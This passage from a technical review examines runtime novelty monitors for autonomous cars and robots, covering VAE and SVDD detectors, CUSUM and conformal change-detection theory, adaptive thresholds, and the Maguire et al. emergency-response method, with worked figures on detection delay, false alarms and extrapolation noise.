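In the braking test, a car drives at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. One neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and another controls the brakes. The car should stop one to three metres short of the vehicle. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images covered 0 to 20. On normal test images, the distance estimate was off by 0.56 metres on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle.

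Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs in which the rain gradually increased. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 runs and went above 20 in the other 92. They measured the detection delay from the frame at which the rain passed 20.

| Detector | N | Allowance d | Threshold h | Runs with a false alarm | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 of 108 | 17.9 |
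| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 of 108 | 19.8 |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 of 108 | 18.7 |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 of 108 | 18.5 |
| SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 of 108 | 17.8 |
| SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 of 108 | 13.3 |

Both detectors caught all 92 runs with heavy rain, typically within a second. At 97 km/h, a car that has not yet slowed down covers about 25 metres in 18.7 frames, a quarter of the distance to the stopped vehicle. Each simulation ended at the first alarm, so the test did not measure how much time was left before the collision or whether the car could still have stopped.

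The delay would also be longer if counted from when the rain started to increase. Rain that starts at 5 and rises by 0.3 per frame takes 50 frames to reach 20. An alarm 18.7 frames later would come almost 70 frames, or three and a half seconds, after the increase began.

The evidence on false alarms is thin. A normal run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 normal runs total less than 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Two false alarms in that time would mean a rate of about ten an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for values of d and h that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 runs, which makes the results look better than they would on new runs.

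In one normal run, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly. The p-values dropped and the total rose, but both recovered once the car had passed the sign. In the 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos reduced this effect by weighting each pixel's error by the pixel's influence on the distance estimate, so errors in reconstructing a sign count for little if the sign barely affects the estimate.

A second test used a network that steers a car directly from camera images, ten times a second. An attacker had painted black lines on the road to steer the car off course. The VAE had only 506 training images and 127 calibration images, but the detector flagged all 105 attacked drives. Only 69 of those drives ended in a crash. In the other 36, the detector correctly flagged an unfamiliar road, but the alarm would have been false as a crash warning. Cai and Koutsoukos report no delays or false alarms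 for this test.

Repeated sampling also takes time. On the test computer, the VAE detector needed 37 milliseconds per frame for ten reconstructions and 75 for twenty. At 20 frames a second, each frame must be processed within 50 milliseconds, so the detector could not have kept up with the camera using twenty reconstructions. The SVDD detector took about two milliseconds per frame.

### How much delay fewer false alarms cost

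Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly for factory quality control and similar uses. In the form that E. S. Page published in 1954, CUSUM assumes that the designer knows the distribution of the scores both before and after the change. Let f₀(x) and f₁(x) be the probability densities of a score x before and after. Each new score then adds the logarithm of their ratio:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t)]).

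A score that is more probable after the change than before it raises the total, and any other score lowers it or leaves it unchanged. After the change, the average contribution per frame is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two distributions, measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a change by e, about 2.7, and a tenth of a nat multiplies them by about 1.1.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do much better than this one when false alarms are rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts. If the average time between false alarms is at least R frames, then for large R

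average detection delay ≥ (ln R) / D, approximately.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound simply. A detector must collect ln R nats before it stops, or chance alone will trigger it too often, and each observation after the change supplies D nats on average. Lorden proved the bound for the delay under the least favourable data before the change. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Lai later derived the same limit for the average delay.

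*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that with a threshold of b, CUSUM's time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b and its delay is about b/D. Setting b to ln R therefore gives the smallest possible delay, to a first approximation. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for independent data with known distributions.

Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames a second and each frame after the change carries 0.1 nats of information. For one false alarm an hour, R is 72,000 and ln R is 11.2, so the delay is about 112 frames, or 5.6 seconds. The delay rises to 135 frames (6.7 seconds) for one false alarm every ten hours and 181 frames (9 seconds) for one every thousand hours. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 23 frames. Doubling the information per frame halves the delay, so a better anomaly score usually shortens the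 delay more than a looser limit on false alarms does.

If the scores follow a bell curve and the change shifts its centre by m standard deviations, D is m²/2, so a tenth of a nat corresponds to a shift of only 0.45 standard deviations. A single-frame threshold that produces one false exceedance an hour lies 4.2 standard deviations above the normal average. After the shift, a score would exceed it about once in 11,000 frames, an average wait of nine minutes, whereas CUSUM needs 5.6 seconds. CUSUM's advantage is small for large shifts. With a shift of three standard deviations, the single-frame threshold takes less than half a second on average.

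Gradual changes follow a different rule, because the first frames carry almost no information. Suppose the average score rises by 0.01 standard deviations per frame. The evidence collected after t frames is roughly 0.01² · t³/6 nats, which reaches 11.2 after 88 frames. Limiting false alarms to one every ten hours raises the detection time to 93 frames. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the rate of increase is known in advance, but stricter limits on false alarms can add little delay when each frame contributes more evidence than the last.

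The formula treats frames as independent, so the delays it predicts for video are far too short. If the scene changes only every ten frames and the nine frames in between add no information, an hour contains 7,200 separate observations instead of 72,000. At 0.1 nats per observation, the detector needs about 89 observations, which take 888 frames or 44 seconds.

A broad definition of normal also makes detection slower. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers the case where the designer knows only that the normal data follow one of a set of distributions. D is then the divergence from the closest member of that set. For example, each frame of heavy rain provides less evidence if normal driving includes light rain than if normal driving includes only sunshine.

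Even if a CUSUM detector averages one false alarm an hour, about one time in ten the first false alarm comes within six minutes, because the waiting time is roughly exponentially distributed.

### When the distribution after the change is unknown

A car's designer can record plenty of reconstruction errors in normal driving but can't know what errors every novel situation will produce, so f₁ is unknown. Conformal bets don't need f₁ because they assume only that novelty makes p-values small. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), which Cai and Koutsoukos cite, used them for this reason.

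But a gambler who bets continuously from the first frame gets poorer during normal driving. A fair bet multiplies the money by 1 on average, but most sequences of bets lose money and a few win a great deal. With c = 0.5, the logarithm of the money falls by an average of 0.19 per frame, reaching about −13,900 after an hour of normal driving. Even if each frame after a change adds 1 nat, which is a lot, recovering the losses takes 13,900 frames, or almost 12 minutes.

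Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that this kind of delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, the delay approaches or exceeds 9% of that time, which would be more than five minutes after an hour of driving.

CUSUM removes most of the problem. The detector in *Testing randomness* (2019) divides the gambler's current money by the lowest amount since the last alarm, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a chosen threshold. The logarithm of this ratio is a running total that can't fall below zero. If the data are exchangeable, the average number of frames between false alarms is at least the threshold, so a threshold of 72,000 would guarantee at most one false alarm an hour on average. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) confirms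 the guarantee and finds in experiments that the method also detects changes efficiently.

The delay still depends on the bet. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas constructed cases in which the bet is poorly suited to the change and the delay grows with the square root of R instead of its logarithm. For R = 72,000, the square root is 268 and the logarithm is 11.2, although the constants also matter. Their method learns the anomaly score from the data, splits its stake among many bets, and restarts them at every frame. As R grows, its delay approaches ln R / D, the same limit as for a detector given both distributions. However, the result requires independent observations, as the classical theory does, so it doesn't solve the problem of dependence between similar video frames.

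### A separate threshold for each moment of a task

When a robot repeats one task, the designer can avoid the problem of dependence between frames by treating each run as a single observation. Frames within a run are closely related, but successive runs are usually nearly independent.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this to monitor robot arms that learned their tasks by imitating people. Their method, FAIL-Detect, computes an anomaly score at each step of a run and compares it with a threshold that changes over the course of the task. A fixed threshold must be set high enough for the most difficult moment, such as lowering a nut onto a peg, so it is too high during easier ones.

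The threshold needs only successful runs, which Xu and colleagues divide into two groups. From the first group, they calculate the average score μ(t) at each step t and a width w(t), which is larger at steps where successful runs vary more. For each run in the second group, they find the largest value of

(score at step t − μ(t)) / w(t)

at any step. They then choose q so that 95% of these values are no larger than q, and set the threshold at μ(t) + q · w(t). A new successful run should stay below it from start to finish with a probability of at least 95%. The false-alarm rate is thus 5% per run, however many steps a run has.

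The 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs in the second group, because with fewer, even a threshold set by the highest run guarantees less than 95%. Xu and colleagues had between 70 and 693 runs in simulation but only 12 to 23 on the real robots, and 12 runs can guarantee only 92%.

They tried several anomaly scores, but not reconstruction error. The best overall was logpZO, which uses a network trained to turn normal observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

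With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing would give 50%. A designer who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse than 76%.

Xu and colleagues tested the changing threshold itself by applying it to STAC, an earlier monitor with a constant threshold. STAC measures how much the robot's planned actions change from one planning step to the next. The table shows the results for four simulated tasks under normal conditions, with times in simulation steps.

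| Task | Average length of a successful run | Detection time, constant threshold | Detection time, changing threshold | Weighted accuracy, constant → changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a square nut on a peg | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 → 0.76 |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| Assembling a tool frame | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 → 0.37 |
| Moving a can | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 → 0.22 |

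With the constant threshold, alarms came long after a successful run would have ended. STAC adds up its score during a run and compares the total with the totals of successful runs, so it can hardly raise an alarm early, when the total is still small. The changing threshold made detection faster on every task and in four further tests in which Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm partway through.

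It was not always more accurate. Weighted accuracy gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer. Since 98% of the can runs succeeded, the score of 0.22 on that task means the monitor caught only about a fifth of the failures. With the camera moved, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.46 on the hammer task and from 0.26 to 0.05 on the can task.

Many of the alarms came at the moment of failure, when the logpZO score jumped as the nut slipped out of the gripper or the hammer fell. An alarm at that moment can stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it is too late to prevent the drop.

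The method also assumes that a given step, such as step 100, falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every run. If a robot starts folding a towel a few seconds late, the monitor compares its scores with the threshold for a later stage. Ordinary driving has no fixed sequence of stages, so the method suits repeated tasks much better than open roads.

On the real robots, conditions absent from the training data, such as a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, raised the scores of successful runs too. Most of the scores produced many false alarms with thresholds set under normal conditions, and in some cases the monitor marked nearly every successful run as a failure. Xu and colleagues got better results after recomputing the threshold from successful runs in the new conditions.

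### How an adaptive threshold can hide a slow rise

Some methods recompute the threshold automatically and continuously. This helps because the scores of many machines drift for harmless reasons, such as the time of day, and a fixed threshold then produces repeated false alarms.

A well-known method is adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give its update rule. Applied to an anomaly score, it works as follows. The designer chooses a target share a of frames that may exceed the threshold. At each frame, the monitor sets the threshold so that a share a_t of recent scores lies above it, and then updates a_t:

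a_(t+1) = a_t + g · (a − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't, and g is a small step size. Every exceedance lowers a_t and so raises the threshold. Every frame without one lets the threshold come down slightly.

After T frames, the actual share of exceedances differs from a by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (T · g),

where a₁ is the starting value. This holds for any data, with no need for exchangeability. Take a target of 0.5%, a starting value of 0.5% and a step size of 0.005. Over an hour at 20 frames a second, the share must end up between 0.22% and 0.78%, which is 160 to 560 frames.

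This guarantee is a serious drawback for a novelty monitor. It holds equally for an hour of sunshine and an hour of thickening fog, so the number of exceedances is little help in telling which the car has driven through. Lin and colleagues use the rule to set a safety margin around predictions of a robot's future state, so worse predictions widen the margin and make the robot's monitor more cautious. When the rule sets a novelty threshold instead, worse reconstructions raise the threshold and make the monitor more tolerant.

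Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, adapt the p-values instead. Their method, for industrial sensors and similar signals, takes the error of a pretrained forecasting model as the anomaly score. It ranks each new error against past errors, but gives every past error a weight between 0 and 1:

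p = (1 + total weight of past errors ≥ the new error) / (1 + total weight of all past errors).

After every ten readings, the method adjusts the weights so that the latest p-values are spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be under normal conditions. It does this for forecasts from 1 to 15 steps ahead and takes the median of the 15 p-values.

On seven collections of signals, using the Chronos forecasting model, the adaptive method had a false-positive rate of 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for p-values from a fixed calibration set. Its detection score was also higher, at 0.91 against 0.86. That score counts an entire anomalous stretch as detected if the method flags any point in it, and Martinez Gil and colleagues chose each method's threshold with hindsight. On a measure that covers all thresholds and allows for small timing errors, the two methods scored almost the same (0.44 and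 0.42).

Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that their method detects the transition into an anomalous stretch and then quickly adapts to it, which limits repeated alarms. This is useful if an operator has already responded to the first alarm. But a slow change may never trigger an alarm, because it has no sharp transition.

In one of their simulations, a signal's average drifts gradually while the forecast stays at zero, so the errors tend to grow. The adaptive p-values matched the correct ones much better than p-values based on the first 100 readings did. But the simulation defines the correct p-value relative to the signal's current average, so a perfect monitor by that standard would not respond to the drift at all. An early-warning monitor would instead need to detect the growing mismatch with the first 100 readings.

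A monitor with an adaptive threshold can miss a slow rise in reconstruction error because the threshold rises too. Suppose the monitor flags any error more than three standard deviations above the average, with both figures computed from the last minute's 1,200 frames, and the error rises steadily by one of its original standard deviations per minute. The average lags half a minute behind, so the newest error is typically only half a standard deviation above it. The rise also spreads out the errors within the window slightly, which raises the threshold a little more. The share of frames flagged increases from 0.13% to 0.44% and stays there, even after ten minutes, when the error is typically ten standard deviations above its original level. A threshold fixed at three standard deviations above the original average would flag half of all frames three minutes into the rise.

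A faster rise in error isn't necessarily easier to detect. Once a steady rise fills the window, a steeper slope also increases the standard deviation, so the newest error can be at most 1.73 (the square root of 3) standard deviations above the window's average, apart from noise. The monitor is most likely to detect the rise at the start, while most errors in the window are still normal, but it will miss a sufficiently slow rise then too.

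Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show a related weakness in conformal tests that rank each score against all earlier ones. If a change comes early in a long stream, the data from before it become a negligible part of the comparison, and the test adapts to the new conditions. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor avoids this problem because its 2,040 calibration errors are fixed, but this also prevents it from adjusting to harmless drift.

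A slower adaptation rate can separate harmless drift from dangerous drift only if the harmless drift is slower. Daylight fades over about an hour and fog can form in minutes, so a threshold that adapts over an hour might work for both. It would not help with dirt that builds up on a camera over weeks. A designer can also monitor the threshold itself, because it follows a slow rise in the error. In the example above, the threshold climbs by one standard deviation per minute and passes five standard deviations above the original average after about two and a half minutes. An upper limit at that level would catch the rise while still letting the threshold follow smaller changes.

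## Extrapolating the error before a collision with an unfamiliar obstacle

SelfOracle and the monitor by Cai and Koutsoukos react to errors they have already recorded. The method in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* instead forecasts the error about a third of a second ahead and raises an alarm if the forecast exceeds the threshold. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) tested it on a simulated car heading for a stationary obstacle of a kind missing from the VAE's training images. After an alarm, the method takes control of the car for a second and a half, tries braking, throttle and steering commands, and favours those that slow the rise of the error.

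### Forecasting seven frames ahead

An obstacle on the road suits extrapolation because its image grows smoothly as the car approaches. In the 64 × 64-pixel images that Maguire and colleagues used, a parked car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would cover about 7 of the 4,096 pixels at 20 metres, 43 at 8 metres and 173 at 4 metres, assuming the camera has a 90-degree field of view. If the VAE reconstructs all of those pixels equally badly, the parked car's contribution to the mean squared error grows sixfold between 20 and 8 metres and fourfold between 8 and 4 metres. The error therefore stays almost flat while the obstacle is far away and then rises faster and faster.

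The VAE learned from 72,000 images, recorded during one hour of driving around the same simulated town without obstacles. While the car drives, the method fits a second-order polynomial (a parabola) to the last 15 errors:

e(h) = a + b·h + c·h²,

where h is the number of frames from the present. It extends the curve to h = 7 and raises an alarm if the forecasts for h = 5, 6 and 7 all exceed the threshold. At 20 frames a second, the window covers 0.75 seconds and the horizon 0.35 seconds.

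Requiring three high forecasts is meant to guard against error, because forecasts become less certain further ahead. But the three values lie on one smooth curve, so they are not independent evidence. When the curve is rising, the forecast for h = 5 is the lowest of the three, so the rule amounts to testing that value alone. An accurate forecast therefore triggers the alarm five frames, or 0.25 seconds, before a plain threshold test would. At 20 km/h, the car covers 1.4 metres in that time. Noise in the errors can bend the curve and make the alarm come earlier or later.

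Researchers on the same project had also tried to predict the harm itself. Pilly (2022), in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*, reports on four years of research at HRL Laboratories for the US Air Force. One network predicted the next frames of an Atari game and whether the player was about to lose a life. Deaths are rare, so the first version was right about most frames but poor at recognising deaths. It improved when the researchers also marked the 40 frames before each death as dangerous. Its predictions of danger in the next frame then reached a precision of about 80% and a recall of nearly 90%.

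Both figures fell at longer horizons, and Pilly puts the accuracy of death prediction at about 50% ten steps ahead. He concludes that reliable short-term prediction needed more research, and that the project still had to replace the ideal predictor assumed in its work on emergency responses with a working one. Like the collision monitor of Cheng and colleagues, such a network also has to be trained on recorded failures, which do not exist for collisions with unforeseen obstacles.

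### A separate threshold for each stretch of road

Maguire and colleagues picked each threshold after looking at the range of normal errors. The nine test scenarios took place at five locations in the town, and the threshold was 35 at location A, 38 at B and C, 29 at D and 32 at E.

They also describe a more systematic procedure, which works like SelfOracle's but allows any type of distribution. For location A they fitted a Burr Type III distribution, for which the share of normal errors below e is

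F(e) = [1 + ((e + 0.103) / 25.985)^(−16.926)]^(−1.115).

Setting F(e) to 0.995 gives a threshold of 35.65, close to the value of 35 used in the tests. The median of the fitted curve is 26.1.

According to this curve, lowering the threshold at location A from 35.65 to 35 raises the share of normal frames above it from 0.5% to 0.68%, or about 490 frames an hour. At A, 14% of normal frames would exceed the threshold of 29 used at D, but only 0.17% would exceed the 38 used at B and C. The VAE evidently reconstructs some streets much better than others, even in the town its training images came from.

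A single threshold for the whole town would have to be about 38 to avoid frequent false alarms at B and C. At D, the error would then have to rise nine units further before triggering an alarm. Separate thresholds avoid this delay, but only on roads where someone has already measured the normal errors, and a change in the light or weather could make those measurements out of date.

### Choosing commands by their effect on the error

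After an alarm, the method replaces the car's own commands for 30 frames. Each command consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first runs from full braking (0) through coasting (0.5) to full throttle (1), and the second from full left to full right. The method has no model of how these commands will affect the error in a situation it has not met before, so it has to try them. It uses Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding a good setting in few trials, and repeats three steps at every frame:

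1. It smooths the recorded errors and subtracts the previous value from the latest one. The result is the rate of rise that followed the last command.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the commands tried since the alarm and the rates that followed them. For any command a, this model gives a predicted rate μ(a) and a variance σ²(a), which is small near commands already tried and larger elsewhere.
3. It applies the command with the lowest value of μ(a) − √(β · σ²(a)).

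(The paper gives the formula with a plus sign, the usual form for finding a maximum.)

The number β controls how strongly the method favours commands it has little information about. It starts at 0.07 and falls to zero after five frames (a quarter of a second), and from then on the method picks the command with the lowest predicted rate. Old measurements become less relevant as the car gets closer to the obstacle, so the method penalises a rate measured τ frames ago, apparently by adding 6.15 · ln(τ) + 0.1 to it. This penalty is 0.1 after one frame, 4.4 after two and 14.3 after ten.

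Maguire and colleagues minimise the rate at which the error rises, rather than the error itself, because sometimes no command can bring the error down. If an obstacle blocks the whole road, the error keeps rising as long as the car moves towards it. Braking can only make the error rise more slowly and level off sooner, which lowers the rate. If the car can steer around the obstacle, the error may fall, making the rate negative.

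Judging actions by the level of the error can make the wrong one look better. In an invented example, full throttle takes the error from 36 to 40, and braking in the next frame takes it from 40 to 42. Throttle looks better by level because 40 is lower than 42, but braking looks better by rate because the error rose by 2 instead of 4.

A single frame is too short to show much of a command's effect, though. A car braking at 8 m/s² slows only from 5.6 to 5.2 m/s in one frame, so the next change in the error depends mostly on the speed the car already had. The smoothing also mixes in the effects of earlier commands. Each measured rate is therefore only a rough guide to the last command's effect, which may explain some of the failures in the tests.

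### Nine obstacles in a simulated town

In each scenario, CARLA's autopilot drove the car towards one obstacle with its collision avoidance switched off. Without a response, the car hit the obstacle every time. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car avoided the collision, first with the optimized commands and then with random ones.

| Obstacle | Location | Threshold | 20 km/h, optimized | 20 km/h, random | 30 km/h, optimized | 30 km/h, random |
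|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | A | 35 | 80 | 10 | 82 | 5 |
| Garbage container | B | 38 | 65 | 20 | 90 | 25 |
| Motorcycle | B | 38 | 75 | 35 | 75 | 10 |
| Red car | C | 38 | 75 | 50 | 80 | 25 |
| Vending machine | C | 38 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 70 |
| Blue car | D | 29 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| Cash machine | D | 29 | 75 | 30 | 70 | 25 |
| Orange car | E | 32 | 70 | 25 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Street sign | E | 32 | 80 | 15 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
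| Average | | | 71 | 24 | 68.8 | 25 |

The 20 km/h tests used the whole system, with 20 runs per obstacle. In 180 runs, the optimized commands avoided 128 collisions and the random ones avoided 43. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the figures for single obstacles are imprecise. For example, if the car avoids 15 collisions in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 51% to 91%.

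In the 30 km/h tests, Maguire and colleagues triggered the response by hand, at the same point for both kinds of command. This makes the comparison between the commands fair, but it does not test the detector or use the thresholds in the table. The paper does not give the distance at which the 30 km/h responses began, so the similar averages at the two speeds don't show that speed made little difference.

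Some of the lowest success rates came at locations D and E, where the road curves. Swerving around an obstacle towards the inside of a bend requires sharper steering than swerving towards the outside. Smaller obstacles were easier to avoid there. At 30 km/h, for example, the car avoided the street sign in 57.5% of runs but avoided the orange car at the same location in only 25%.

In plots for the green car, the optimized commands also had their intended effect on the error, which typically rose more slowly and levelled off at a lower value than with random commands or none. In some runs the error fell because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view.

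### Eight metres was enough to stop

At 20 km/h, the alarm came when the car was on average about 8 metres from the obstacle. At that speed, the car would cover 8 metres in 1.44 seconds and hit the obstacle just before the 1.5-second response ended. Maguire and colleagues blame late detection for some of the collisions and note that the car often came close to avoiding them.

Yet a car that brakes hard on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², can stop from 20 km/h in 2 metres. This leaves a margin even if the 8 metres is the distance between the centres of two cars, which would put their bumpers about 3.5 metres apart. If the simulated brakes work like real ones, braking fully at the alarm would probably have prevented most of the collisions, including many of the 29% that the optimized commands did not prevent.

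The tests did not include full braking. The comparison with random commands shows that the reconstruction error contains information about which commands help, but not that searching for a command works better than a fixed rule, such as the switch to cautious driving in Richter and Roy's robot. Maguire and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate a general principle, not build the best obstacle-avoidance system for a car. The principle may be more useful for machines without an obvious safe action, such as a small aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air.

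They did not compare the forecast with a plain threshold either. If the forecast gained the full 0.25 seconds, a plain threshold would have raised the alarm at 6.6 metres instead of 8, which is still enough distance to brake from 20 km/h. The gain in metres grows with speed. At 50 km/h, the forecast would gain 3.5 metres and raise the alarm at about 10 metres, but a car needs 12 metres to stop from that speed, so the alarm would still come too late.

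The paper reports no false-alarm rate, and every test run had an obstacle. At location A, 490 normal frames an hour exceed the threshold of 35. If these come in clusters of 30, there would be roughly 16 episodes an hour, although a test on forecasts may raise more or fewer alarms than a test on the errors themselves. Each false alarm is also more serious than in SelfOracle, which only issues a warning. In this system, a false alarm hands the car to a procedure that starts by trying out commands, possibly including full throttle or a sharp turn, when nothing is wrong.

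A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but leave less time to respond. On the Burr curve, one normal frame an hour exceeds a threshold of 50.5. If the error's excess over its normal median grows in proportion to the obstacle's area in the image, an error that reaches 35 at 6.6 metres would reach 50.5 at 4 metres. An accurate forecast would then trigger the alarm at about 5.4 metres, or 0.97 seconds before the collision at 20 km/h. Reducing exceedances from 490 an hour to one would therefore shorten the original 1.44-second warning by roughly half a second. This estimate depends on the far tail of a curve fitted to a single stretch of road, so the actual loss of warning time could be quite different.

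### When a lower error means a safer car

The response is based on the idea that a machine becomes safer as its surroundings become more familiar. Maguire and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that flies too close to the ground, where the airflow makes it hard to control. Climbing returns it to conditions it can handle. In their driving tests, the idea worked because the obstacle was the only unfamiliar thing in view. The error therefore roughly measured how large the obstacle looked, so a command that slowed the error's rise usually kept the car further away or turned it aside.

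A lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean less danger when the danger is familiar. An autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic reconstructs an oncoming vehicle well, so swerving into that vehicle's lane to avoid an unfamiliar object could lower the error. The car's turns towards the next lane would have been dangerous if there had been oncoming traffic.

Some dangers also have little visual detail. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, compared novelty detectors for a walking robot and found that those based on reconstruction error had trouble recognising a blocked path when the image contained few visual features. The VAE's reconstruction error also caused false alarms on scenes with fine texture. If a robot chose its movements by reconstruction error, these weaknesses would also affect its steering, and it might move towards a blank wall to get away from a hedge.

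In other cases nothing the machine does affects the error. If fog thickens over the whole road or the camera fails, the error rises whether the car brakes, accelerates or turns. The differences between the measured rates are then mostly noise, so they give the optimization no useful information. Slowing down would still be sensible, but the car would not learn that from the error.

Even a real drop in a novelty score may not mean that the machine is back in familiar conditions. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) reported that a VAE's likelihood scores for familiar and novel images overlapped considerably. The researchers therefore used the VAE to reconstruct each image so that it looked more like the training data, and gave the reconstruction to the collision-avoidance system. On a real car, this averted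 more crashes than using the original images in almost every comparison.

### Later ways to respond to an alarm

The direct follow-up, *A-EMS*, also works by slowing the rise of the VAE's error, again in simulated driving. It needs 30 to 80 data points to find a response, compared with about 30 in the original paper. At 20 frames a second, collecting 80 data points takes four seconds, during which a car at 20 km/h travels 22 metres.

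Wang and colleagues avoid most of this trial and error by locating the novelty in the image. InFeR computes a novelty score inside the network that steers the robot, then traces the score back to the parts of the image that contributed most. If those parts are on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it reverses its last movements. If several attempts fail, it stops and asks for help.

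Wang and colleagues tested this with obstacles that suddenly appeared close to the robot. In 20 trials, the robot detected 18 obstacles and recovered from 17. A version that picked its recovery movements at random also detected 18 but recovered from only 11. When the camera images went black, the robot correctly asked for help in all 20 trials. The tests used a real robot but did not include a comparison with the method of Maguire and colleagues, and they concern recovery after a failure has begun more than early warning.

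*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that tests familiarity and safety separately. It overrides a robot's planned action if the model's uncertainty about the result is too high, or if a learned safety value for the predicted next state is too low. A familiar but dangerous state passes the uncertainty test but should fail the safety test. However, the safety value has to be learned in advance, and the filter has to rely on the uncertainty test where that learning does not apply.

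Two systems try to return a robot to a state from which it can continue its task. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) realigns the robot after a novelty score has exceeded its threshold several times in a row. *Rewind-IL* (2026) sends the robot back to an intermediate state verified before deployment. According to the *Rewind-IL* paper, monitors such as FAIL-Detect can mistake harmless drift for failure, even with a threshold that changes over time. A robot arm on a table can often go back to an earlier state, but a moving car has to deal with the obstacle in front of it.

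The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) chooses among braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle on one side and reversing. It generates a path for the chosen manoeuvre, and a verifier checks the path before the car moves. If the verifier rejects it, for example because it would lead to a collision, the system adjusts the path or tries another manoeuvre. A bad first guess therefore uses computing time, whereas the method of Maguire and colleagues has to carry out each command on the car to find out what it does. But the check requires a usable description of the surroundings, which Maguire and colleagues assume the car no longer has in a truly novel situation.

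## How the window, the curve and the horizon affect the extrapolation

Maguire and colleagues fitted a parabola to the last 15 reconstruction errors and extrapolated it up to seven frames ahead. They didn't report how accurate these forecasts were, but the settings alone determine how strongly a forecast responds to noise. A parabola fitted to 15 errors responds so strongly that lowering the threshold would often be a better way to get an earlier alarm.

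### How a fitted curve magnifies noise

Suppose each error is a point on a smooth curve plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, independent from frame to frame. A least-squares fit picks the line or parabola with the smallest sum of squared distances from the last M errors. For a line, the forecast h frames ahead equals the average of the M errors plus the fitted slope times D, where

D = h + (M − 1)/2

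is the number of frames from the middle of the window to the forecast. The average has a variance of σ²/M, and the slope has a variance of 12σ²/(M(M² − 1)). Their errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the forecast is

σ² · [1/M + 12D² / (M(M² − 1))].

Hammett, in *Notes on uncertainties in extrapolating a multiple regression*, derives an equivalent formula for fusion researchers, who use results from existing machines to predict those of larger ones. A parabola also has a curvature, which adds

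σ² · 180 · (D² − (M² − 1)/12)² / (M(M² − 1)(M² − 4)).

Guest (1950) addressed this problem in *Estimation of the Error at a Point on a Least-Squares Curve*, which includes curves and tables for fitted polynomials.

For 15 errors and a forecast seven frames ahead, D is 14 and the three terms are 0.07, 0.70 and 7.62. The standard error is σ times the square root of their sum. This gives 2.9σ for a parabola and 0.88σ for a line, which has only the first two terms. These figures and the table are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from the paper by Maguire and colleagues. Each table entry is the standard error of the forecast divided by σ.

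| Window (frames) | Line, 5 ahead | Line, 7 ahead | Line, 20 ahead | Parabola, 5 ahead | Parabola, 7 ahead | Parabola, 20 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.1 |

Handel and Tichavsky (1997) showed in *Asymptotic Noise Gain of Polynomial Predictors* that a longer window never increases the noise in such a forecast, and that the horizon stops affecting that noise once the window is long enough. But a long window helps only if one curve fits all of it. If an obstacle came into view half a second ago, most of the errors in a three-second window come from before it appeared, when the road was empty.

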